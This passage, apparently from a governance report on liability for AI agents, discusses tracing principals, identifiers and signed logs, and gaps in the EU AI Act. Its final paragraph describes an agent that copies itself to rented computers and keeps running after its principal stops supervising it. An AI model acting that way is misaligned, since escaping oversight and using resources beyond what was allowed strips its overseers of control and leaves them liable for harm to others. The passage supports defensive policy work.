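Liability deters only if victims can find the principal. Suppose the empty tables cost the restaurants 12,000 euros in total and the hotel gains 3,000. If the restaurants can trace and claim only a tenth of their losses, the hotel pays 1,200 and still makes a profit. Kolt supports identifiers that link an agent's actions to a responsible party, and logs of what the agent did. Reid and colleagues add that each organisation should sign its own logs. A signature prevents the organisation from presenting a different version later, though it does not prove that the log is true.

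Regulators are unlikely to fill the gap soon. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the European Union's AI Act poorly suited to agents. Most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk, and not every agent qualifies. The EU has also postponed those obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and agents make it harder to determine which of them is responsible.

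The hardest case is an agent that copies itself to rented computers and keeps running after its principal has stopped supervising it. Reid and colleagues place this case at the edge of what the deploying organisation can control. A court might hold that organisation liable, but a judgment would not stop the copies. The companies that rent out the computers and supply the models could still close the accounts the copies use, if someone can tell them which ones they are.
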